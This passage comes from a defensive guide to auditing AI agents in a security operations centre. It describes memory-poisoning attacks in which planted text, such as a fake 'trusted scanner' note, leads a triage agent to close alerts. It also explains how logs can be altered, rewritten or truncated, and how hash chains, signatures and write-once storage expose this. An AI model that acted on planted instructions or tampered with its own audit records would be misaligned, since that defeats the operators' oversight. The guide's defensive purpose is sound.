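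Newer models still differ widely in how often planted text leads them to take a wrong action. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six of them through 60 simulated sessions of office work in November, with 150 planted items for each model. With no defence, the items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, 28% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the model, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

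The harness also affects how often an agent stores malicious instructions and how often they affect later sessions. Dash and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using a benchmark of 3,240 cases. OpenClaw stored 34.3% of the malicious instructions and HERMES 66.7%. Of those stored, 17.4% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 64.7% in HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search. An auditor can find these settings and design choices in the harness's documentation and then confirm them with a test.

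A third factor is what the memory already contains. An earlier attack called MINJA, which needs only ordinary user access, had reportedly planted over 95% of its entries and succeeded over 70% of the time. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested it on an agent that answers questions about patient records, trying to make the agent return a different patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine entries in memory, two of them about the same patient, it succeeded 7% and 0% of the time. The rates rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten entries per question instead of three.

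This result probably doesn't extend to the scanner note, though it is encouraging for an agent with a full memory. The retest used one pair of patients and two small, older models. The genuine entries helped because they concerned the same patient and crowded out the false one. An attacker can choose a subject the store has no entries on, such as an address no one at the company has seen before. In Motwani's experiment on Claude Sonnet 5.5, planted values succeeded 86% of the time when they filled a gap and 42% when they contradicted something the user had said. Torres and colleagues gave five memory designs a simulated working week of genuine emails and meetings before attacking them, and the agents still stored about 98% of the planted entries and acted on about 60%.

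### Defences and where they fail

Several defences work well on one model and badly on another:

| Defence | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised instructions not to save memories from outside text (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none of the false memories about a user's preferences or beliefs, down from 64.2% | Kimi K2.6 fell from 95.0% to 6.2%, but rose to 64.6% when the attack adapted |
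| Trust score that a model gives each entry (Sunil and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini let no poisoned entry into memory | It rejected all 23 candidates, including genuine ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stored 54 poisoned entries with perfect scores |
| Checklist at writing and a screen at retrieval (Torres and colleagues) | Attack success averaged below 12% on three models | It averaged 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, and no one tested attacks that adapt |
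| Source labels that the model can read (Motwani) | Success fell to 1% or less on four models | It remained at 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama 4 Maverick |
| Source labels that the harness enforces (Motwani) | No planted item succeeded on five models | 4.7% succeeded on Llama 4 Maverick, because the simulated user approved them |

Enforced labels look like the best choice for the SOC, because they depend least on the model. The harness marks as untrusted everything the agent writes after reading an outside document. An untrusted entry can't start an action, and before the agent uses one in an action, the harness shows a person the entry and its source. Under these rules, the agent could still read the scanner note, but it couldn't close an alert based on it until someone had confirmed the address. This works only if the SOC counts closing an alert as an action.

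The protection still depends partly on the person who confirms. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the bad requests instead of a tenth, attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 15.3% of the time. The SOC can reduce this risk by sending the question to someone with independent information, such as a network team with its own list of scanners, rather than to an analyst who might just reread the email.

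Enforcement also makes agents less able to work on their own when no one is attacking. In Motwani's experiment, the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. Agents needed one exchange with the user about each genuine fact from outside before they could rely on it. A triage agent reads far more outside text than an office assistant, so it would have far more to ask about. The SOC could limit the questions to notes that would lead the agent to close an alert or relax a check.

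Trust labels can become wrong when the harness merges entries. In the version without enforcement, the harness combined a user's answer with untrusted notes on the same subject and marked the result as untrusted. The agent then asked the user again. Of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 exchanges with the user, 55 concerned something the user had already told it. Marking the merged entry as trusted would be more dangerous, because the agent would treat an outsider's claim as if it came from the user. An auditor can test for both mistakes by saving a trusted and an untrusted note on one subject, waiting for the harness to tidy its memory, and checking how the result is labeled.

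### How to check the notes store

The auditor first identifies who and what can influence the store's contents, not just which account can write to it. To do this, the auditor can put a harmless false fact in a test email, a log entry, a ticket and a web page, then check whether the agent saved any of them. The auditor also compares the results with the SOC's rules on what the agent may save. Dash and colleagues recommend precise, narrow rules over instructions to save whatever seems relevant. For example, the SOC could let the agent save findings about dangerous addresses but require it to take exemptions from investigation only from a list that the network team maintains, which by itself would have kept the scanner note from doing harm.

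Each note also needs a record of where it came from (its provenance), which should include the time, the session that wrote the note, and the email, log entry or other item behind it. The harness has to add these details because models can't reliably identify which of several sources in their context a claim came from. If the harness combines notes, the new note should list all their sources. The auditor can take 30 notes and try to trace each back to its original item. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, describes poisoned memory as a long-term failure of provenance.

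Separating memory by user or task limits how far a false note can spread. In Sunil and colleagues' hospital scenario, all staff shared one memory, so one user's false entry could affect another's patient. An auditor can test the separation by saving a harmless note as one user, or during one kind of task, and trying to retrieve it as another user or during a different kind of task. Strict separation isn't always useful, because it would stop the triage agent from using notes from one case to help with another. The SOC might keep one shared store for findings about attackers but not let notes from phishing cases affect decisions about servers.

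Expiry limits how long a false note can stay in memory, but it also removes useful notes. Motwani's harness deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions, and the share of requests where the agent couldn't find a detail it needed rose by one to four percentage points. At 2,000 sessions a day, the triage agent would reach that limit in about 14 minutes, so the SOC should set expiry in days. The right period depends on what the note is about. A note about who uses an internet address may be out of date within a month, while a confirmed scanner can stay on the list until its contract ends.

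A memory system may still return a note that has expired or been withdrawn. Some systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it, which helps auditors reconstruct what the agent's memory held at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems with pairs of old and new rules, such as an old rule that allowed staff to delete audit logs after 24 hours and a new one that prohibited it. None of the five enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both rules and always ranked the old one higher, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The auditor should withdraw a test note, ask a question that the note would answer, and check whether the harness retrieves it.

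The auditor then reviews a random sample of the notes. Suppose the store holds 3,600 notes and the auditor reads 300. If 1% of the notes are false, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If the scanner note is the only false one, the chance of including it is about 8%. A random sample can estimate how reliable the notes are overall, but it is poor at finding a single planted entry. The auditor should add a targeted sample of notes that exempt something from investigation, came from outside the company, or turned up in unusually many sessions. Reading notes on the same subject together makes the auditor more likely to spot entries that are harmful only in combination.

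Comparing the store with an earlier copy narrows the search further. Every added, changed or missing note should match a recorded session, an expiry or an approved correction. A change without one of these explanations suggests someone edited the store directly. The comparison can't reveal a false note that was already in the earlier copy, so the company should keep copies from several dates where the harness can't alter them.

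### Practising a rollback

Restoring an old copy of the whole store is the simplest way to remove a bad note, but it also removes good ones. If the SOC waited until the end of November to restore its 5 October copy, it would lose nearly two months of good notes. Removing only the bad notes is difficult. Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their poisoned memories and checked the stores afterwards. The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but kept every genuine entry they should have in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

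Repair rates varied widely, even with the same model and memory system. GPT-5.5 with the A-MEM memory system repaired 93% of its poisoned cases in the OpenClaw harness and 24% in HERMES. A vendor's results from a different harness from the SOC's would therefore be weak evidence that a rollback will work in the SOC.

Recording where an agent's notes came from makes the bad ones much easier to find. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without source labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the agents had saved were still in memory, depending on the model, while none remained with labels. Motwani didn't measure how many good entries were also lost. The labels covered whole sessions, so a genuine fact from the same session as a malicious document would have been removed too. Labels that identify the individual email would avoid some of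 this loss.

If a memory store doesn't record where its entries came from, research tools can help choose which ones to remove. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks suspicious entries after someone has noticed harm, partly by testing how the agent behaves without them. A high rank is a reason to examine an entry, but it doesn't prove that an attacker planted it.

The SOC should practise a rollback on a copy of the memory store before it needs a real one. Someone plants a few harmless false notes, lets test sessions build on them, and asks the team to remove them all. The auditor records how long this takes, how many false notes remain and how many good ones are lost. The exercise should include tickets and session summaries, because the agent may otherwise read a false claim there and save it again.

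### Tracing the scanner note and its effects

Suppose the auditor examines the triage agent's store for the period ending 29 November. Of the 3,600 notes, 90 describe an address, machine or sender as safe. Provenance shows that 14 came from outside the company. The auditor checks those 14 against the network team's records and finds a match for 13. The remaining note lists 203.0.113.40 as a trusted scanner, and its source is the email of 6 October.

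Without provenance, the note would have looked like the agent's own conclusion, because the harness's account wrote every note. The auditor would have had to check all 90 notes, and the company would have had no direct way to find the email or other notes based on it.

The SOC first saves a copy of the note as evidence, then blocks the harness from retrieving it and tests the block. The auditor looks for entries that repeat the claim. Two later notes list the scanner note among their sources. The auditor also searches the tickets and session summaries for the address and finds no other copies that the agent could have read.

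The auditor now needs a list of the decisions that the three notes could have affected. By 29 November, the original note had been in the store for 54 days, and the agent had handled about 108,000 alerts in that time. The harness's retrieval records show that only 58 sessions had at least one of the notes in context. The agent closed the alert in 40 of them. The other 18 also belong on the list, since a note may have led the agent to lower an alert's priority or skip a search. The list should also cover sessions after 29 November, until the block took effect.

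If the harness didn't record retrievals, the auditor would have to search all 108,000 alerts for the address. That search could miss an alert about a different address on the same network, for which the harness might also have retrieved the note. An agent like HERMES loads its memory at the start of each session, so the note could have been in the context every time, and retrieval records would narrow the list much less.

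To see which outcomes the notes changed, the SOC can replay the 40 closed alerts with the original evidence, once with the notes and once without. It should remove all three notes together, since any one might be enough to close an alert. It should also repeat each replay several times, because a model can answer differently each time. In a similar test by Gao and colleagues, removing the planted entries corrected 89% to 96% of the poisoned responses, depending on the class.

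In this example, the agent escalates seven of the 40 alerts without the notes. Analysts should reinvestigate those seven first and then the other 33, because the agent may have wrongly closed some of those 33 for a reason unrelated to the notes.

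## What to record about each action

The auditor could narrow 108,000 alerts to 58 sessions because the harness was already recording which notes it retrieved before anyone suspected the scanner note. A company can't go back and record what a past session read, so it has to decide in advance what an auditor will need to know about an action.

### The questions behind the fields

An auditor will want to know which agent took an action, for whom and under what authority, as well as what input started the work, what else the agent had read, what it tried to do and what happened. An ordinary firewall log gives only the account name and the result. The agent's action records have to include the rest, and some of it is easy to leave out.

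Each record needs to identify the agent by name and by the versions of its model, harness and standing instructions. If the triage agent suddenly closed more alerts in mid-October, an auditor could then check whether any of the three had just changed. The record also needs the version of the approval rules in force at the time, because an auditor might otherwise judge a September action by November's rules.

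Refused and failed attempts need records too. Suppose hidden text in an email leads the triage agent to request the isolation of the payroll server 14 times in an hour, and the harness refuses every time. A log of completed actions would be empty, yet the refusals may be the best evidence that someone is attacking the agent. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format with five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied by a rule, and escalated to a person or a more senior agent. A timeout needs a further check, since the tool may have isolated the machine even though its reply never arrived.

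The harness should record every memory note that it puts into a session's context and every one that the agent writes. A date on the note itself is not enough. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security research, gives an example of a memory entry that includes the time an agent last retrieved it. From that field, the auditor could have found only the latest session that used the scanner note.

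This is a full record for the laptop in the accounts department, which the triage agent isolated on the eleventh call of its session:

| Question | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Which action? | Record R-40817, call 11 of session S-2093, 12 October 2026 |
| Which agent? | Triage agent, using its own service account; harness 4.2; the model's name and version; standing instructions, version 18 |
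| For whom? | No person asked for it; the agent's owner is the head of the SOC |
| Under what authority? | Permission to isolate laptops; approval rules, version 7, which require an analyst; analyst 14 received the request at 09:41:17 and approved it at 09:42:51 |
| What input started the work? | Alert A-88213, with a stored copy of its text |
| What else had it read? | Results of calls 1 to 10, including email M-5520 and a summary from the web reader, both labelled as outside text; notes N-2107 and N-2290 |
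| What did it try to do? | Isolate laptop ACC-031, using version 2.3 of the isolation tool |
| What happened? | Success; the system that manages the laptops confirmed the isolation at 09:42:54, as its own event D-7719 |
| What did it write to memory? | Nothing in this call |
| What produced the record? | The harness, which wrote the request at 09:41:17 and the result at 09:42:55 |

If the analyst had refused, the record would show the refusal and the reason, and there would be no event D-7719. The agent wrote the note about the phishing campaign later in the session, and that note has a separate record that lists email M-5520 as its source.

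An ID is useful only while the original exists. If the company deletes reported emails after 30 days, auditors could no longer retrieve M-5520 by late November. The harness should therefore save its own copy of any outside text that the agent read before a consequential action.

The harness writes the record in two parts, the request before the action and the result after it. If it wrote only a single record afterwards, a crash just after it isolated the laptop would leave no trace of the action. With two parts, the auditor would find a request without a result and could check the laptop. Sharif's format labels each record as written before, during or after the action. Only a record written beforehand can show that a check took place before the agent acted. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format requires a record before any action that changes an outside system.

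The label could be wrong, however. In Sharif's worked example, the record of a sanctions check is labelled "before" but includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which no one could have known in advance. An auditor can test the label by comparing when the log store received the record with when the target system acted.

The SOC also has to decide what the agent may do when the harness can't write the first part of the record. Blocking firewall changes until logging works again seems sensible. If the SOC also blocks isolations, an attacker could disable the log to keep the agent from cutting off infected machines, so analysts would need a way to isolate machines themselves.

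### Published formats and principles

No adopted standard defines these records yet. Sharif's proposal is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. The IETF's page for the first version, from March, listed it as an individual submission with no agreed status. A vendor that advertises compliance with the format is therefore following one person's proposal. The product may still be good, but the auditor has to check its records against the questions above.

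*Clawed and Dangerous* gives an annotated example of a record for one tool call, in which an agent reads a file. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe it as illustrative and warn that no one has validated it in production. The record links the session, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call and the temporary permission that allowed it. With those links, an auditor could find every call that used a particular permission after the agent changed its plan.

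The paper shows why such links are needed with a scenario in which hidden text makes a coding agent read stored credentials and send them to an outsider. The log lists both calls, and each looks normal. Nothing connects the data the agent read to the data it sent, so no one notices for days. The example record includes labels for where data came from and which later step received it. Other researchers have paid little attention to this problem. None of the ten security benchmarks in the review tested whether an agent's audit records were complete.

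The two formats answer different questions well:

| What the auditor needs | Agent Audit Trail | Example in *Clawed and Dangerous* |
|---|---|---|
| The person the agent acted for | No dedicated field | User's ID and a hash of the request |
| Model version | Optional | Included |
| Rule that allowed or blocked the action | Optional reference | Name, version and decision |
| Reason for a refusal | Optional list of codes | The decision, without a reason code |
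| Human involvement | Escalations and overrides | No field for an approver |
| Exact parameters | Hash only | Readable text and a hash |
| Memory reads and writes | No dedicated record type | Separate record for each stored entry |

Sharif's format has 12 mandatory fields, but several of the fields that matter most to the SOC are optional or missing. A company that adopts the format should make the model version and the rule reference mandatory, and add fields for the responsible person and for memory. The format allows extra detail within a record, so the company can make these changes without violating it.

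A larger problem is that Sharif's format records only hashes of inputs and outputs. It forbids the raw text in the record to protect personal data. The laptop record would therefore show that the agent used the isolation tool, but not which machine it isolated. The format lets a company keep the raw text in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record's ID. An audit needs that second system, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't replace a lost one. Hashes also don't reliably hide short, predictable values. If the tool's only parameter is a machine's name, anyone with a list of the company's machines can hash each name until one matches.

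Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out an auditability principle in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. The principle requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards, but it doesn't specify a format for the records. The report makes the agent's developer responsible for building the logging, the company that uses the agent responsible for configuring it and protecting the logs, and whoever coordinates several agents responsible for keeping their records consistent. For the triage agent and its web reader, the security vendor would have to build logging that connects the two, and the SOC would have to switch it on and check it.

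Bengio and colleagues also want the log to capture how retrieved information influenced a decision. The log can list the notes and emails in the context window, but to find out which of them changed the decision, someone has to replay the session without them, as the SOC did with the scanner note.

### Where to capture the records

A company can record an agent's calls in the harness, in the systems that the tools reach, or at a gateway, a program between the two through which tool calls pass. Each of these capture points misses something:

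| Capture point | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The alert, the context, retrieved notes, approvals and refused requests | Use of the agent's credentials outside the harness, and what a tool did after accepting a call |
| Gateway | Every request and reply that passes through it, including requests it refuses | Calls by another route, notes the harness reads directly, and approvals given inside the harness |
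| Tool's own system | Changes to that system, whichever route the request took | Requests that something else refused earlier, and the alert, person and text behind a change |

The harness has the most information, but it is also part of the agent under audit. A fault in the harness could cause both a wrong action and an inaccurate record of it. Sharif considers an agent's records of itself weaker evidence because the agent could omit or alter them. His draft recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records once an outside authority has verified the agent's identity. He argues that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out.

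However, a lack of incentive does not make the gateway independent of the harness. The two may share a fault if they come from the same vendor, and an administrator who runs both can switch off both logs. The auditor should ask who controls each source, which accounts can change its settings, and how its records reach storage.

Two independent sources can reveal far more gaps than one. Suppose the harness and the gateway each lose 1% of records at random. Each would miss 240 of the triage agent's 24,000 daily calls, but both would miss the same call only about 2.4 times a day. Comparing the two logs would reveal the other losses. This advantage disappears if both sources depend on the same equipment. If they send their records through one collector and it fails for an hour, both logs will be missing the same 1,000 or so calls, and comparing them won't reveal the gap.

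Matching records is easiest if the harness gives each call an ID and passes it to the gateway and the target system. In the laptop record, event D-7719 provides this link. If a system can't store an outside ID, the auditor has to match the account, time and parameters instead. That usually works for the 40 isolations and firewall changes a day, but it is less reliable for thousands of similar log searches.

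For the SOC, the harness and the tools' own systems are probably the best two sources of records to start with, because the firewall and the laptop management system already keep logs. A gateway is more useful for tools with poor logs, such as the web lookup. Neither the tools' logs nor a gateway can provide a complete second record of what the model read, because only the harness assembles the full context. The gateway can confirm the search results and emails that passed through it, and the notes store may have its own log of retrievals. The auditor should compare a few stored prompts with both records.

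### Whether to keep the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they request an action. Bengio and colleagues want developers to log this reasoning, including plans that the agent considered and rejected. Sharif's format stores only an optional hash of this text, so an auditor can't read the reasoning from the record.

An agent's recorded reasoning can help explain a decision that the other records leave unclear. Suppose the triage agent searched the logs, found nothing and closed a real alert. Its reasoning might show that it took the empty result as proof that nothing had happened, or that it misread the time zone and searched the wrong hour. The SOC would fix these two problems differently. The auditor can check the second explanation against the search.

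But the reasoning may not reflect what caused the action, which is one reason Anthropic revised its first account of the Claude incidents. An auditor can use the reasoning to decide what to check, but should not accept it as proof of intent. The optional confidence and risk scores in Sharif's format call for the same caution, since an agent deceived by an attacker may rate a harmful action as safe.

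Written reasoning can also contain secrets. The triage agent might copy a password from a log line into its reasoning, or name an employee under investigation. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become an attack surface because they may hold sensitive tool parameters and user inputs. Hostile text from an email can also end up in the log and could mislead another AI system that later reads it, as happened with Google's Cloud Assist.

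On balance, the SOC should keep the model's reasoning but store it apart from the action records, let fewer people read it, and log who does. A shared ID can link each action to its reasoning. The harness should fill in the action record from its own data, never from the model's account of what it did. The auditor should also find out whether the model's developer supplies the full reasoning or only a summary, because a summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

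### How much space the records take

Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes up to 2 KB, so one record before each call and one after it take up to 4 KB. At 4 KB per call, the triage agent's 24,000 daily calls produce 96 MB a day, or about 35 GB a year. With full prompts and outputs, at 60 KB per call, the total is 1.44 GB a day, or about 526 GB a year.

Much of that larger figure is repeated text, because the harness resends the whole context at every step. If a session makes 12 calls and its context starts at 32 KB and grows by 5 KB between calls, the prompts total 714 KB, but the last one is only 87 KB and contains all the text from the others. Storing each piece of text once would cut the yearly volume of prompts to about 64 GB. The harness would have to save each piece as it arrived, before a summary could replace it.

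Even 526 GB of full text fits on an ordinary disk, but it may be expensive to keep on a log platform, since some charge by the gigabyte. Instead of discarding the full text, the SOC can put it in cheaper storage and send only the short records to its searchable platform.

Keeping the full text of only a sample of sessions would save more, but it could leave an investigation without evidence. If the SOC had kept one session in 100 at random, it would have had a 56% chance of keeping none of the 58 sessions in which an agent read the scanner note or the notes based on it. Keeping the full text of every session with a consequential action would be better than random sampling, but it would still miss wrongly closed alerts unless the SOC counted closures as consequential.

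### Testing whether the log is complete

A log can have every necessary field and still omit some actions entirely. In October, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The security company Illumio published the survey, which covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells products that restrict which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits from such findings.

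Other surveys have found similar problems. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that in one, 46% of respondents said they could not easily and completely produce a record of everything a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. They also collected opinions and did not test any logs, so some respondents may be wrong about their own records.

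A company can test its log by running scripted, harmless actions on test machines and checking that each one appears in the log. If the auditor runs 300 actions and finds them all, the log is probably missing no more than about 1% of records, with the same 95% confidence as for the 300 replayed alerts. For the triage agent, that could still mean up to 240 missing records a day. If the auditor runs 3,000 actions and finds them all, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or 24 a day.

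Showing that the log is missing no more than one record a day would take about 72,000 scripted actions, as many as the agent normally takes in three days. Comparing two independent logs of the real calls makes more sense at that scale. Scripted actions are still useful for finding records missing from both logs, because the auditor knows which records should exist.

These limits hold only if the scripted actions resemble the real ones. Isolations and firewall changes make up 40 of the agent's 24,000 daily calls, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about five of them. The auditor should test each important type of action separately, along with refused requests, approvals, memory writes and changes to the agent's settings. If any record is missing, the team should find and fix the cause, then repeat the test, because the same fault may affect every action of that type.

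Gaps in the log can also depend on how someone words a request. In July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes used a file without naming it in the audit log. This could happen by chance or because a user deliberately caused it, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The chief technology officer of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier. Even 3,000 runs of a test script could have missed the problem if every request was worded in the usual way.

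Microsoft rated the flaw important and scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025, but told Pistachio that it did not plan to notify customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix, in which the audit record listed the files that Copilot had consulted. The entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), mentions no direct harm. The fix changed only how Copilot logged later requests, so an auditor using Copilot records from before the fix should allow for missing entries.

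The flaw also shows the value of a second source. When Copilot opens a file, the audit log by design records it under the Copilot interaction, not as a file the user opened. So when the Copilot record left out the file, the auditor had no ordinary file-access entry to compare it with.

Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found another gap when they tested whether Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, logged every event it was supposed to. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026), they describe creating an agent, changing its settings, waiting 24 hours for the records to arrive, and comparing the log with Microsoft's list of events. The log lacked four kinds of event: changes to an agent's authentication, changes to its conversation logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version. An insider with permission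 to edit an agent could have switched off its conversation logging without leaving a record of the change.

Microsoft fixed all four by 5 October 2025. When Datadog Security Labs retested in November, two were missing, and in March 2026 the log still did not record them consistently. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A log that passes a completeness test can therefore fail it a few weeks later. The SOC could run 20 scripted actions every day, including at least one of each important type, and check the log for them the next morning. It would notice within about a day if the log stopped recording one of those types altogether. It would also reach 300 actions every 15 days.

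## How to protect the records from alteration and deletion

A daily test can confirm that records are arriving, but someone could still change or delete them afterwards. Products that promise to prevent this usually call their logs "immutable", a word that runs together four different properties. Suppose the triage agent opens the firewall to an outside address, and an administrator wants to hide it. Whether the administrator can succeed depends on all four:

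| Property | What provides it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can detect a change | Hash chains, hash trees and signatures, with a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere | No one compares the copies, or the change came before the latest copy |
| The storage refuses a change | Write-once storage, and accounts that can only add records | Someone changes the record before it reaches the storage |
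| Someone can detect an omission | A second record from a system that the harness doesn't control | The action bypassed both systems |
| The entry was true when the harness wrote it | Nothing in the log itself, only a comparison with the system that the action changed | Both systems share a fault, or one person controls both |

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. With a good function such as SHA-256, whose values are 32 bytes long, no one can in practice find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

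h(n) = H(h(n−1), r(n))

Here r(n) is the text of record n and H is the hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value.

In this example, the hashes are invented and cut to four characters. The administrator changes "allow" to "block" in record 2.

| Record | Hash in the log | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the logs for 198.51.100.7 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
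| 2. Allow traffic to 198.51.100.7 (now "block") | c07e | 51d2 |
| 3. Update the ticket | 8b14 | e6a3 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 51d2 for record 2, but the log has c07e. The administrator could replace c07e with 51d2, but record 3 would then fail the check because its hash covers the old value. If the administrator also replaces record 3's hash, 8b14, with e6a3, the whole chain passes. A computer could recompute and replace the hashes for a day's 24,000 records in seconds.

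A hash chain offers little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole file, unless the latest hash is stored somewhere that person can't reach. If the network team wrote down the latest hash as 8b14 at the time, a chain that now ends in e6a3 reveals the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that moves decisions about agents' tool calls to a separate machine, has the same limit. Its chain exposes individual edits and deletions, but a privileged user's rewrite of the whole table shows up only if someone compares it with an outside copy.

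Deleting the newest records is even easier. If the administrator removes record 3, the chain ends at c07e and every remaining link is correct. A crash can also delete the newest records. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may run and chains a record of each decision. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, then crashed it. Seven decisions that the service had already sent out disappeared from the log, at least one in each run, and every chain still passed its check.

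With the database's normal setting, the service saves each record before it answers, and returns no answer if the save fails. Shaw tested this version in 70 runs, most of them with a crash, a frozen component, a full disk or some other fault. Across 155,946 requests, no decision that reached a client was missing from the chain. This version is slower because the service has to add each customer's records one at a time. On a laptop, it processed a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. The triage agent averages about 0.3 calls a second, so the limit would hardly affect the SOC.

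Such a log lists decisions, including some about actions that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An auditor should check what the client does when it gets no answer. The product Shaw tested lets the call run by default and leaves a marker in a local file, so a company that wants to block unrecorded calls has to change the setting.

### Signatures and keys that change

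Anyone can compute a hash, but making a digital signature requires a private key, which others can check with the matching public key. If the harness signs every record, an administrator who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can't rebuild the chain with valid signatures.

Signing the records only helps if the administrator can't get the key. Anyone who takes over the harness's server can read a key stored in a configuration file there. A hardware security module is safer because it signs records without releasing the key. However, an intruder who controls the server may still be able to make the module sign false records, including new versions of old ones.

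Changing the key after every record protects the earlier records. The harness starts with a secret key and gives the auditor a copy. After each record, it hashes the current key to get the next, then deletes the old one. Hashing can't be reversed, so an intruder who breaks in after record 15,000 finds the key for record 15,001 but can't work out any earlier key. The auditor can recompute every key from the first and would notice if anyone had altered the first 15,000 records.

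The intruder could still delete the last 500 records, but couldn't write convincing replacements, because the harness has already deleted the keys for those positions. The log would therefore stop or show a gap. The triage agent makes about 17 calls a minute, so someone should notice within minutes if its log stops. This protection depends on the harness deleting its old keys, including any copies in backups, and on the auditor guarding the first key, since anyone who has it can forge the entire log.

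In the 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described this way of protecting earlier log entries. They noted that no one can rely on entries a machine writes after an intruder fully controls it, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adopts the same limit.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

To check one record in a hash chain, an auditor needs all later records, or at least their hashes, up to the latest trusted hash. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes this much quicker. The logging system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

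With four records, the system combines hashes 1 and 2 into one value and hashes 3 and 4 into another, then combines those two values into the root. To prove that record 2 belongs to the tree, the company gives the auditor the record, hash 1, and the combined value for records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with hash 1, combines that result with the value for records 3 and 4, and checks that the final result matches the root.

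Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 14 levels of pairing holds up to 16,384 records and one with 15 levels holds up to 32,768, so a proof for one of the triage agent's 24,000 daily records needs 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. If the SOC stores the request and the result of each call as separate entries, the proof needs 16 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

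The short proof also protects confidentiality, because the company can show an outside auditor the record of one firewall change without revealing the other 23,999 records. A related proof, called a consistency proof, shows that today's tree contains yesterday's records unchanged, with new ones added only at the end. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that lets anyone check which website certificates have been issued, relies on both kinds of proof.

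A hash tree has the same weakness as a hash chain. Someone who controls the whole tree can rebuild it with altered records, so someone else has to keep a copy of the original root hash.

### Write-once storage and outside copies

Write-once storage prevents records from being overwritten or deleted until a set date, even by an administrator. Hashes and signatures would only reveal an edit afterwards.

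How well a lock protects records depends on who controls its settings. Some storage services have a mode in which privileged accounts can remove the lock, and closing a cloud account may destroy even locked records. An auditor can create a locked test record, then use the company's most privileged account to try to delete it, overwrite it and shorten its lock period. All three attempts should fail and appear in the logs.

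Write-once storage also protects records only after they reach it. If the harness uploaded its records once an hour, up to 1,000 of them would be waiting in an ordinary file that an administrator could edit.

Anchoring means placing a copy of the latest hash or root outside the control of whoever keeps the log. The company could send it to an outside auditor or a timestamping service. If it sends a copy every 10 minutes, about 167 records accumulate between copies. Someone who takes over the log just before the next copy can rewrite all of them without contradicting any hash held outside. Sending a copy every minute reduces this to about 17. The SOC could also send one immediately after each of its 40 daily isolations and firewall changes, whose records are the most worth falsifying. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred of the newest entries at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint.

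An outside hash can reveal changes to the log only if someone checks the log against it. The auditor should get the hashes for a few randomly chosen dates directly from whoever holds them, recompute the hash of the log up to each date, and check that the two match. The company also needs a second full copy of the log, managed by different administrators, because a destroyed record can't be recovered from a hash.

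### Records that were missing or false from the start

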